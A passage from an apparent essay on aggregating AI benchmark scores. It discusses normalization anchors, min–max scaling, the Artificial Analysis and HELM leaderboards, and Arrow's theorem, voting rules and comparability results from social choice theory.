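The tester still has to choose the anchors, and here that choice can decide the winner. Pass rates and rubric grades have a lowest and a highest possible value, but preference ratings don't. On the normalized scales, A leads B by 0.060 on the pass rate and trails by 0.044 on the rubric. If the rating range is *r* points wide, B's 40-point lead adds 40/*r*, and B comes first only if

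$$\frac{40}{r} > 0.060 - 0.044\ldots = 0.0155\ldots$$

B comes first when the range *r* is below about 2,570 points. With anchors of 500 and 2,500, B still leads, but only by 0.694 to 0.692. With a range of 3,000 points, A comes first.

Testers can disagree about which anchors to use even when a scale has natural limits. A tester who would not consider a model with a pass rate below 50% might use 50% and 100% as anchors. If the other two components keep their original anchors, this change doubles A's lead on the rescaled safety score and puts A ahead overall, 0.779 to 0.770.

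Replacing each rating with the predicted win rate against a fixed baseline model gives the scores natural limits of 0% and 100%, but the ranking then depends on the choice of baseline. With model C as the baseline, B's lead of five percentage points is enough to keep it first. If the baseline is instead a model rated 900, B's lead is only one point, and A comes first.

The main argument for fixed anchors is that people can debate them before seeing the results, as Moffat recommended for the numbers assigned to categories. Anchors can also mark levels that matter outside the test, as the health limits did in the pollution index. A tester can also start with the exchange rate and choose ranges and weights to match it. If a company decides that one percentage point of safety is worth 20 rating points, it can divide safety by a range of 100 and the rating by a range of 2,000, then weight them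 equally. Ranges of 100 and 1,000 would produce the same ranking if the rating had half as much weight as safety.

### Min–max scaling in TML-bench

Some benchmarks have no obvious anchors. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on four data science competitions from the website Kaggle. The models had to build programs that predict, for example, which bank customers will leave. Some competitions score predictions by AUC, which measures how well they separate two outcomes and has a maximum of 1. Others use root mean square error, which has no upper limit and is better when lower.

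Pinchuk took each model's median result over five runs, reversed the sign of the error scores, and applied min–max scaling separately for each competition and time limit. Rank-based scores would also have put everything on one scale, but Pinchuk points out that min–max scaling preserves the relative size of the gaps between scores within each setting. That is a good reason to prefer it when nobody has agreed on what counts as a good or bad error. Welfare economists have derived a related rule from axioms about combining people's preferences.

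Pinchuk acknowledges that the normalized scores depend on the range of results among the models tested. In the bank competition with a 20-minute limit, the strongest models had AUCs close to the best score of 0.928, but Nemotron-3-Nano scored only 0.813. A gap of 0.004 between two strong models therefore counted for at most 0.035 on the normalized scale. If the scores had ranged only from 0.920 to 0.928, the same gap would have counted for 0.5.

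The weakest result can also be the noisiest. In a foot-traffic forecasting competition, GLM 4.7 Flash had a median error of 0.108 with the 20-minute limit, against 0.065 for the best model, but the middle half of its runs ranged from 0.070 to 0.222. If it was the weakest model in that setting, a rerun with a median of 0.222 would have nearly quadrupled the gap between the best and weakest models, which is the unit used to rescale every score.

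### Ratings in the Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index combines capability benchmarks, but it involves the same problem of combining percentages with preference ratings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 is a weighted average of nine evaluations. One of them, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects and has a weight of 15%. Its result is an Elo rating that combines head-to-head comparisons with rubric results. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, reports that the index rescales this rating as (Elo − 500)/2000 and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

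On the index's 100-point scale, each AA-Briefcase rating point adds 15/2000 = 0.0075 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, has a weight of 10%, so each percentage point on it adds 0.1 points. One percentage point on Terminal-Bench therefore adds as much to the index as about 13 rating points on AA-Briefcase.

The leading models' scores span only a small part of the 2,000-point range. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the top 15 entries run from 1,653 to 1,811. That 158-point gap accounts for only about 1.2 points on the index, although the component has a weight of 15%. Min–max scaling over the same 15 entries would raise that to the full 15 points.

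Whether 1.2 points is too little depends on what users care about. A 158-point gap between two ordinary Elo ratings means the stronger model wins about 71% of the time. In the index, this gap counts as much as completing about eight more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench. That equivalence seems defensible, but readers can't see it from the published weights of 15% and 10%.

The choice of range can also affect how large a leader's margin looks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a four-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on version 4.1 of the index. The component with the most weight, at 20%, was GDPval-AA v2, another rating for office work. Fable 5 led on it by 1,818 to 1,638. In August, Artificial Analysis listed the formula for this component as (Elo − 500)/2000. If the June version used the same formula, the rating gap accounted for 1.8 of the four points. A range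 of 1,000 instead of 2,000 would have doubled that contribution to 3.6 points.

Even with fixed anchors, the index can shift because the ratings themselves can change. The June version of GDPval-AA set human performance at 1,000, while Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the reference point for both GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase to make ratings more stable as new models arrive. If such a change raised every AA-Briefcase rating by 100 points and the formula stayed the same, every model would gain 0.75 points on version 5.0 of the index. The order would stay the same unless clipping affected some models, but old and new scores would no longer be comparable. Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase ratings used in the official total, although the ratings on its website can change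 later. Freezing them protects published totals from such shifts.

### HELM's move away from win rates

Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* ranked models by mean win rate on its early leaderboards, HELM Classic and HELM Lite. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of other models it outscores, and the mean is taken over all benchmarks. Later leaderboards, including *HELM Arabic* (2025), report a mean score instead.

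The change came in March 2025 with HELM Capabilities, which covered 22 models and five benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks already measured the share of correct answers or instructions followed. The fifth, WildBench, grades conversations from 1 to 10, so HELM mapped 1 to 0 and 10 to 1. With these fixed anchors, one point on WildBench's original scale counts as much as about 11 percentage points on any of the other benchmarks.

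The first of Stanford CRFM's two reasons for the change was that a mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison. Adding D to the running example would not reverse A and B under this rule, because both outscore D on every component and so gain equally. But the order would reverse if the tester instead added two models that each had a pass rate of 93%, a preference rating of 1,000 and a rubric grade of 2.0. A outscores them on all three components and B on only two, so A's mean win rate would rise from 0.500 to 0.750 while B's would stay at 0.667.

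The second reason was that small changes in a score can swap two models' ranks. With 22 models and five benchmarks, overtaking one other model on one benchmark raises the mean win rate by 1/105, or about one percentage point. The gain is the same whether the model's score rose by a tenth of a point or by ten points. With the mean score, a small change on one benchmark changes the mean only slightly.

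HELM's old rule, the mean win rate, had the advantage of using only the order of models on each benchmark. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged, so the tester doesn't have to choose a range. This makes it a reasonable choice for components that are only ordinal, if the set of models is fixed and the gaps between models are larger than the noise. HELM's new rule requires the stronger assumption that a percentage point is worth the same on every benchmark.

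Correcting for chance might have changed which model ranked first on HELM Capabilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash led with a mean score of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Two of the five benchmarks were multiple-choice, but HELM did not correct for chance. Claude had the highest score on both, so a correction would have enlarged its leads there and narrowed the overall gap of 0.005.

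## What Arrow's theorem says about combining benchmark rankings

Since adding two weak models reversed A and B under the mean win rate, a tester might look for a better rule that also uses only the order of the models on each benchmark. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, proved that every such rule has to give up at least one of five reasonable-looking conditions. Arrow was studying how a group of people who rank the same options could arrive at one ranking for the whole group. The theorem carries over to benchmarks if we treat each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. In the running example, the three voters rank the candidates like this:

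| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pass rate | A | B | C |
| Preference rating | B | A | C |
| Rubric grade | C | B | A |

### Arrow's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form. The table restates them for benchmarks.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings that the benchmarks could conceivably produce. |
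| Social ordering | The result ranks all the models from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If every benchmark ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too. |
| Non-dictatorship | No benchmark always gets its way. (A benchmark is a dictator if the overall ranking puts one model above another whenever that benchmark does, whatever the other benchmarks show.) |
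| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders A and B. |

With three or more models, no rule satisfies all five. With only two models, a majority vote among the benchmarks would do.

The proof works by shrinking a group of benchmarks. Call a group decisive if the overall ranking puts one model above another whenever every benchmark in the group does. By the Pareto condition, the group of all benchmarks is decisive. Now take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, G and H. The rule has to work for any rankings, so it has to work for these:

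| Benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part G | X | Y | Z |
| Part H | Y | Z | X |
| All others | Z | X | Y |

G and H both rank Y above Z, so the overall ranking does too. If it also puts X above Z, it matches G and contradicts all the other benchmarks. If it doesn't, Z is level with or above X, so Y is above X, and only H ranks them that way. In either case, the overall ranking matches one part, G or H, against all the other benchmarks on some pair of models. By independence, it does so whenever the benchmarks split over that pair in the same way, wherever they rank the third model.

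If G prevails on one pair, it prevails on every pair. Suppose G prevails on X over Z, and consider rankings in which G has X first, Z second and Y third, while all the other benchmarks put Z above both X and Y. The overall ranking puts X above Z because G does, and Z above Y because every benchmark does. So X is above Y, even if only the benchmarks in G rank them that way. Repeating this step for the remaining pairs shows that G is decisive, and the same argument works for H. We can therefore keep splitting the decisive group until it contains a single benchmark, which is a dictator.

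### Mean win rate and the Borda count

The mean win rate gives up independence. It produces the same ranking as a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century French mathematician, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, point out. Under the Borda count, a model gets one point for each model it outscores on each benchmark. With *m* models, *n* benchmarks and no tied scores,

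$$\text{mean win rate} = \frac{\text{Borda points}}{n(m-1)}$$

The divisor is the same for every model, so it can't affect the order. Here are the points in the running example, before and after a tester adds the two weak models from the last section, E and F. Each has a pass rate of 93%, between A's and B's, and ranks below A, B and C on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | A | B | C | A, with E and F | B, with E and F | C, with E and F |
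|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pass rate | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Preference rating | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rubric grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

B leads A 4 to 3 at first, but A leads 9 to 8 afterwards. Both models gain two points on preference and two on the rubric, but only A gains on the pass rate.

Arrow's independence condition keeps the set of models fixed and compares different results those models might get, whereas this example tests stability when a model is added. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and Arrow added to the confusion by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote. For a violation of Arrow's condition itself, suppose that E and F are on the leaderboard from the start and come last on everything, with pass rates of 75%. B then leads A by 10 to 9. If retraining raises E's and F's pass rates to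 93%, A leads B by 9 to 8, although no model has joined and A's and B's results haven't changed.

The distinction matters little for the Borda count, because a model that comes last on every benchmark gives each rival one point per benchmark and so affects their order no more than an absent model would. But it matters when testers average scores with fixed anchors. With the anchors from the last section, B leads A by 0.804 to 0.792. If B's pass rate fell from 90% to 86%, every benchmark would still order A and B as before, but A would lead by 0.792 to 0.790. Adding models can't change the order of A and B under this average. The average still violates Arrow's condition because it depends on how far apart their scores are as well as which is higher, though few people would call that a defect.

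### Majority votes and cycles

Pairwise majority voting does satisfy independence. Under this rule, one model beats another if more benchmarks rank it higher. B beats A by two benchmarks to one, and both B and A beat C by two to one, so the ranking is B, A, C. Adding E and F can't change any of these results, because each vote depends only on how the benchmarks rank the two models being compared.

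But a new model can leave the tester with no ranking. Suppose model G has a pass rate of 93%, a preference rating of 1,200 and a rubric grade of 7.6. G beats B on the pass rate and the rubric, B still beats A, and A beats G on the pass rate and preference, so the three form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Unlike the inconsistent judges described earlier, each benchmark here ranks the models consistently, and the contradiction appears only when we count the votes.

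A tester can always turn a cycle into a ranking, but Arrow's theorem implies that the method will violate another of the theorem's conditions. Copeland's rule, for example, ranks models by their majority wins minus their losses. B leads A by 2 to 0 without G, but adding G ties them at 1 each, so B's lead depends on whether a third model is included. In *Vote'n'Rank*, a study of voting rules for benchmarks, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured this instability on the language benchmark GLUE. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the existing order. On average, this happened about eight times per run under the Borda count, about three times under Copeland's rule, and never with the arithmetic mean of the scores.

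### Diversity and stability

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) seems to be the first paper to work out in detail what Arrow's theorem means for benchmarks, though researchers had already used voting rules to rank models. Its version of the theorem lets the list of models vary, so the independence condition also applies when models are added. Zhang and Hardt then measured how much real leaderboards could change.

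Researchers took eleven leaderboards based on win rates, ranked the top 20% of models on each against one another, and searched the remaining 80% for the models whose addition would change that ranking most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model moved half or more of the greatest possible distance. On one that scores the beauty of generated images, 40% of the pairs of top models changed order. These are worst cases, and some of the groups are small. The image leaderboard had 26 models, so its top 20% was about five models, and half of the greatest possible distance is only two places. The eleven included one leaderboard for fairness and one for nudity in generated images, but most of the others measured accuracy, coding or image quality.

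Adding models can't change the order of the existing models' average scores, so Zhang and Hardt used a different test for seven benchmarks that average scores. They calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that task closer together but shouldn't change their order. In the calculation, keeping a share *α* of the correct answers multiplies every gap between models' scores on the task by *α*, which affects the overall ranking in the same way as multiplying the task's weight by *α*. The test therefore measures how much the overall ranking depends on the weights.

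When the noise could affect 99% or more of a task's answers, 54% of the pairs on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, compared with 12% on SuperGLUE, another language benchmark. Zhang and Hardt call adding this noise an irrelevant change, but cutting a task's weight to a hundredth is a substantial change. Limiting the noise to at most half of the answers is probably a more informative test, and it still reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

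Zhang and Hardt also measured diversity, on a scale where 0 means that all tasks rank the models identically and 1 means that the rankings are unrelated. SuperGLUE scored 0.13 and the Open LLM Leaderboard 0.82. The more diverse a benchmark was, the more pairs of models could change order, with a correlation of 0.96 for average scores and 0.61 for win rates. This trade-off is an observed pattern and doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. It arises because two models can change order only if some tasks rank them differently. If A outscores B on every task, neither adding a model nor changing the weights can put B ahead. A tester who adds benchmarks because they measure different things should therefore expect a less stable ranking.

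### Cycles and reversals on HELM MMLU

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles and reversals in HELM's results for 23 language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. They treated the metrics for each subject as the voters. On the formal logic exam, three of these metrics produce a cycle:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
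| Response time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Output length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles therefore occur in real results, but this doesn't show that they are common, because a subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models. Three random rankings of three models produce a cycle only one time in 18, but a search over so many combinations is likely to find one. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles on a financial language benchmark, where Bradley–Terry ratings, the Borda count and a majority-based rule all gave the same ranking on the metrics that passed its checks.

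To test stability, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this changed the order of at least one pair of the original models. On the world history exam, for example, adding a version of Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so of those two only Claude lost a place on time. This criterion is lenient too, since a subject counted if just one of the 105 pairs among the 15 models reversed.

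A better guide to how often majority voting works is the team's main experiment, which covered 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of three to six metrics. Together with the 57 subjects, this gave 198,702 profiles, where a profile is one collection of rankings to combine. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, against 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. The difference grows with the number of models, as the results for three metrics show:

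| Number of models | Consistent ranking on HELM MMLU | Consistent ranking with random votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 14.2% |

Real metrics therefore agree far more than chance would predict. But with nine models, majority voting still failed in one profile out of five, and many leaderboards have more than nine models.

### When majority voting gives a consistent ranking

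Majority voting avoids cycles if the voters' rankings have certain kinds of structure. The best known is single-peakedness, which Duncan Black studied in 1948. A set of rankings is single-peaked if we can arrange the models along a line so that each benchmark has a favorite and ranks models lower as they get further from it on either side. The running example is single-peaked with the models in the order A, B, C. The pass rate peaks at A and falls toward C, the rubric grade peaks at C and falls toward A, and the preference rating peaks at B. With an odd number of benchmarks, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking, and the winner is the middle one of the benchmarks' favorites, which here is B.

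With three models, the condition means that at least one model never comes last on any benchmark. A cycle is then impossible, because it requires each model to come last on at least one benchmark. Rankings of real models might meet this condition if the models differed mainly in one respect, such as how cautious they are, and each benchmark rewarded a particular level of caution.

Majority voting also gives a consistent ranking if the benchmark rankings are group-separable and the number of benchmarks is odd. Rankings are group-separable if we can split every set of three or more models into two groups so that each benchmark ranks one whole group above the other, though the benchmarks may disagree about which group is better. With three models, this means that no benchmark ranks a certain one of them in the middle. In the example, that model is C, which comes last on safety and preference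 and first on the rubric. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that cycles are impossible if no two benchmarks disagree about more than one pair of models.

How often these conditions hold depends heavily on what the metrics measure. The table shows the results for sets of three metrics.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority voting gives a consistent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
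| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The first row is unsurprising because the accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. The 99.94% in the second row offers limited reassurance because the overall ranking is consistent mainly by following accuracy. The two accuracy metrics nearly always agree, so they outvote the efficiency metric on nearly every pair. A tester who combined two similar safety benchmarks with one helpfulness benchmark by majority vote would get a similar result, in which helpfulness hardly counted.

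None of these metrics measures alignment. A composite of refusal rates, preference ratings and honesty grades is probably more like the last row than the first, because its components have different purposes. This is a guess until somebody runs the same test on alignment scores.

Gordienko and colleagues turn their results into a procedure that any tester could follow:

1. Rank the models on each benchmark and check whether the rankings satisfy one of the conditions. If they do, use majority voting.
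2. If they don't, count the majority votes anyway. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the result may still be consistent.
3. If it isn't, look for a model that beats every other model.
4. If there is no such model, find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Publish this group as a shortlist, along with the conflicting results inside it, and choose from it according to the user's priorities.

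They also recommend repeating the analysis on resampled questions. On HELM MMLU, the winning model still beat every other model in 87.1% of resamples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

The later steps were needed for most of the 80 datasets in a collection from the OpenML platform, which compares machine learning methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only four datasets satisfied a condition, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking, another 21 had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that excluded at least one model. The procedure can also end without excluding any model. If G joins A, B and C, all four are on the shortlist, because C beats G and G beats B. A set of models that passes the test may therefore fail it when another model is added, and the conditions held less often for larger sets.

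### Objections to applying the theorem

Some philosophers doubt that Arrow's theorem applies to criteria. Voters might have any preferences, but a criterion can rank the same options in only one way, as Susan Hurley argued about moral values. Similarly, once a tester has run three benchmarks on three models, there is only one set of rankings, and the rule only has to work for that set. Gordienko and colleagues also reject unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule work for every possible set of rankings, because metrics behave in systematic ways.

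This is a good answer for a company choosing between three models it has already tested. It is weaker for a leaderboard, because its operators choose a rule before they know which models will enter or how those models will score. Arrow defended the condition on similar grounds, since the rule had to be ready before anyone knew the voters' preferences. There are also impossibility theorems for a single profile, which replace independence with the requirement that the rule treat two pairs of models alike if the benchmarks split over both pairs in the same way.

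Another response is to give up independence. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that the condition is too strict because it ignores what rankings reveal about the strength of preferences. If a voter ranks *z* between *x* and *y*, the expected gap between *x* and *y* is larger than if *z* came above or below both. Maskin proposes a weaker condition, under which the order of *x* and *y* may also depend on how many options each voter ranks between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with a few others that nearly all voting rules meet. On this view, A's gain when E and F are added is reasonable, because two models between A and B on the pass rate suggest that A's safety lead is large.

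Maskin's argument seems weaker for benchmarks than for elections. Maskin infers the gaps from the rankings because there is no reliable way to measure how strongly people prefer one candidate to another. A tester can see from the scores that A leads by six percentage points, with or without E and F. The inference also assumes that nobody can tell the options apart in advance, but companies decide which models to enter on a leaderboard and could submit ten versions of a model that falls in a convenient place. Borda is said to have told critics who complained that voters could manipulate his count that it was meant for honest people.

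*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies a different kind of manipulation, training a model on the benchmark's own tasks. It proves that rigging a benchmark this way is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This is somewhat reassuring, but the proof doesn't cover how easily a company could enter weak models. The mean win rate is still a sensible choice for someone who only wants to know how a model compares with a particular group of rivals, as long as the tester publishes the list of rivals.

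The most important objection for composite scores is that Arrow's framework ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Gordienko and colleagues compare three models on MMLU's human aging exam by accuracy, time and answer length. Each metric ranks a different model first, but the set of rankings is single-peaked, so it passes their test. The resulting ranking places GPT-3.5 above a version of GPT-4 that is nine percentage points more accurate, because GPT-3.5 was a tenth of a second faster and its answers were about a hundredth of a byte shorter on average. This ranking satisfies the independence condition, but hardly anyone choosing a model would accept it.

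Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences because there seemed to be no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Benchmarks report the gaps between models' scores, so testers can use these as well as the rankings. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that knowing the strength of each voter's preferences is not enough to escape the impossibility. The strengths also have to be comparable between voters. For a composite score, this means the gaps have to be comparable between benchmarks.

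## What must be comparable before scores can be added

Whether it helps to know that A leads B by six percentage points, and not only that A is ahead, depends on the benchmarks' scales. In Sen's framework, a combining rule takes the scores as input, and an invariance axiom specifies which renumberings of them must leave the overall ranking unchanged. If each benchmark has its own arbitrary zero and unit, the ranking must stay the same when a tester replaces every score *x* on benchmark *i* with *a<sub>i</sub>x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*, choosing *b<sub>i</sub>* and a positive *a<sub>i</sub>* separately for each benchmark.

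If the zero and unit of each benchmark can be chosen freely, scores are no more useful than rankings, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explain in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Independence means that the overall order of models A and B depends only on those two models' scores. On the safety benchmark, these are 96 and 90, but we can rescale them to 1 and 0, 1,000 and 999, or any other pair in which A's number is higher. The six-point gap therefore carries no information by itself. A third model's score would give it some meaning, for example by showing that A's lead over B is 60% of B's lead over C, but independence rules out using C. The rule can use only the order of the two models on each benchmark, so Arrow's theorem applies again and one benchmark has to be a dictator.

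A tester can avoid this result by making scores comparable between benchmarks or by relaxing independence.

### What each kind of comparability allows

The table shows which aggregation rules remain possible under different assumptions about what is comparable across benchmarks. Every row assumes independence and requires a model that dominates another to rank above it. Some rows also require anonymity, separability or continuity. Anonymity means that exchanging scores between benchmarks does not change the ranking. Separability means that benchmarks on which all models tie do not affect the ranking. Continuity means that very small changes in scores cannot reverse a clear ranking.

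| What is comparable | Renumbering that must not matter | Further conditions | Remaining rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order on each benchmark | A separate increasing function for each benchmark | None | One benchmark decides |
| Gaps within each benchmark | *a<sub>i</sub>x* + *b<sub>i</sub>* | None | One benchmark decides |
| Gaps between benchmarks (shared unit) | *ax* + *b<sub>i</sub>* | Anonymity | Sum |
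| Ratios within each benchmark (fixed zero) | *a<sub>i</sub>x* | Continuity, positive scores | Weighted product |
| Levels between benchmarks | The same increasing function for all | Anonymity, separability | Worst score first, or best score first |
| Levels and gaps between benchmarks | *ax* + *b* | Anonymity, separability, at least three benchmarks | Sum (apart from ties), worst score first, or best score first |

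Most of these results are in the 1977 article or in a later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002).

The proof for the sum comes from the mathematician John Milnor. Suppose model X scores 3, 5 and 10 on three benchmarks and model Y scores 8, 4 and 6, so both total 18.

| Step | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3, 5, 10 | 8, 4, 6 |
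| Sort each model's scores | 3, 5, 10 | 4, 6, 8 |
| Subtract the smaller score in each position from both | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Sort again | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Subtract again | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sort again | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Subtract again | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Anonymity allows the sorting. Subtracting the same amount from both models' scores on a benchmark only moves that benchmark's zero. Neither step can change which model ranks higher, and the two models end up with identical scores, so they were tied from the start. If X's total had been three points higher than Y's, we could add one point to each of Y's three scores to get a model that ties with X. That model beats Y on every benchmark, so X ranks above Y.

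Anonymity is the questionable assumption because it makes a point on one benchmark worth as much as a point on any other, whereas it is natural for people, who should count equally. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that without anonymity but with continuity, any weighted sum with positive weights is possible. A shared unit therefore justifies adding the scores but does not determine their weights, as in the pollution index that added grams of different gases.

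### Products and scores of zero

The result for products follows from the one for sums by taking logarithms, but it depends on the scores being positive. Tsui and Weymark (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, prove that if scores can also be zero, no continuous rule always ranks a dominant model higher. For example, a model that scores 0 and 90 dominates one that scores 0 and 10, but both products are zero. If scores can also be negative, the only continuous rules that satisfy even the weaker Pareto condition rank models by a single benchmark. This matters for HealthBench, where individual responses can score below zero.

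The components in the running example are also on different types of scale. The pass rate is absolute, the preference rating has an arbitrary zero, and the rubric grade may be only ordinal. *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* shows that in mixtures like this one, if nothing links the scales of different groups, a single group determines the whole ranking. To let all three components influence the ranking of A, B and C, a tester would have to link their scales or relax independence.

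### Worst score first

Levels are comparable if we can tell which of two scores on different benchmarks is worse, for instance whether a 60% pass rate is worse than a rubric grade of 7. Suppose we know only how the scores are ordered in this way. Model X scores 50 and 70 on two benchmarks, Y scores 49 and 99, and they tie on everything else. Renumbering the scores without changing their order could make X's 1-point advantage larger than Y's 29-point advantage, so a rule for ranking the models can't weigh one against the other. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that in all such conflicts the rule must either always favor the model with the better low score, here X, or always favor the one with the better high score.

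If we reject the second option, we are left with leximin, which compares the models' worst scores, then their second-worst if those are equal, and so on. This gives extreme priority to the lowest scores. A model that scores 0.51 on one benchmark and 0.52 on nine others beats a model that scores 0.50 on one and 0.99 on nine. Leximin also violates continuity, because raising the second model's worst score from 0.50 to just over 0.51 would reverse the ranking.

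If levels and gaps are both comparable, a tester who gives up full separability can choose a less extreme rule. One family of rules in the 2002 survey sorts each model's scores and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, a gain on the model's worst component counts three times as much as an equal gain on its best.

### Range scaling as a voting rule

Relaxing independence leads to a more familiar rule. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) assume that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Each person's options can then be scored from 0 for their least favorite to 1 for their favorite. An option gets 0.6, for example, if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of their favorite and a 40% chance of their least favorite. Dhillon and Mertens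 prove that the only rule satisfying weakened versions of Arrow's axioms is to add up these 0-to-1 utilities across people. With benchmarks in place of people, this is min–max scaling with equal weights.

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) derive the same rule more simply and explain how their independence condition differs from Arrow's. Arrow's condition treats every other option as irrelevant to the order of A and B, while theirs treats an option as irrelevant only if everyone considers it equivalent to some lottery over the remaining options. A model with a pass rate of 88%, a rating of 1,350 and a rubric grade of 7.5 would be irrelevant in this sense, because it is halfway between A and C on every component. It can't extend the range of any benchmark, so under min–max scaling it can't affect the order of A and B. Model D, whose rating of 1,000 reversed A and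 B earlier, can matter under this weaker condition because no mixture of A, B and C has a rating that low.

The derivation still needs a way to compare people. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, assume that two options tie if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference as a share of the distance between a person's worst and best options. They acknowledge that comparing these shares between people is an ethical judgment that treats everyone as equally capable of well-being, even if they are not.

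Relative utilitarianism gives people equal influence, which is appealing because it prevents anyone from gaining influence by claiming to have stronger feelings. But we have no obligation to give benchmarks equal influence, and min–max scaling gives it even to a saturated test on which all the models are nearly tied. Relative utilitarianism therefore supports min–max scaling as a fair way to vote, not as a way to measure how well aligned a model is.

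### Choosing between scientific theories

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable algorithms for combining these criteria, because reasonable scientists can weight them differently. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats each criterion as a voter and points out that, by Arrow's theorem, there is no acceptable algorithm if Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theory choice.

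Okasha prefers Sen's solution, which is to use more information than rankings. For example, Bayesian scientists multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Both numbers are probabilities, so they contain more information than a ranking, and the product satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Jacob Stegenga objected that criteria such as simplicity and accuracy rarely share a scale. Okasha replies in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015) that they don't have to. If each criterion is on its own ratio scale and has no negative scores, we can still compare a theory's percentage gain in simplicity with its percentage loss in accuracy, which is enough to avoid the impossibility. Okasha agrees that some choices between theories don't allow even this comparison.

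Michael Morreau raised much the same objection as Hurley, that a criterion such as simplicity can rank the same theories in only one way. Seamus Bradley argued that a more nuanced account of scientific rationality avoids Okasha's conclusion. But Morreau also proved a version of the theorem that replaces unrestricted domain with the weaker requirement that the rankings be varied enough. They can be when scientists apply one rule to different sets of theories on different occasions, as leaderboards apply one rule to different sets of models. The debate continues in Boyer-Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026).

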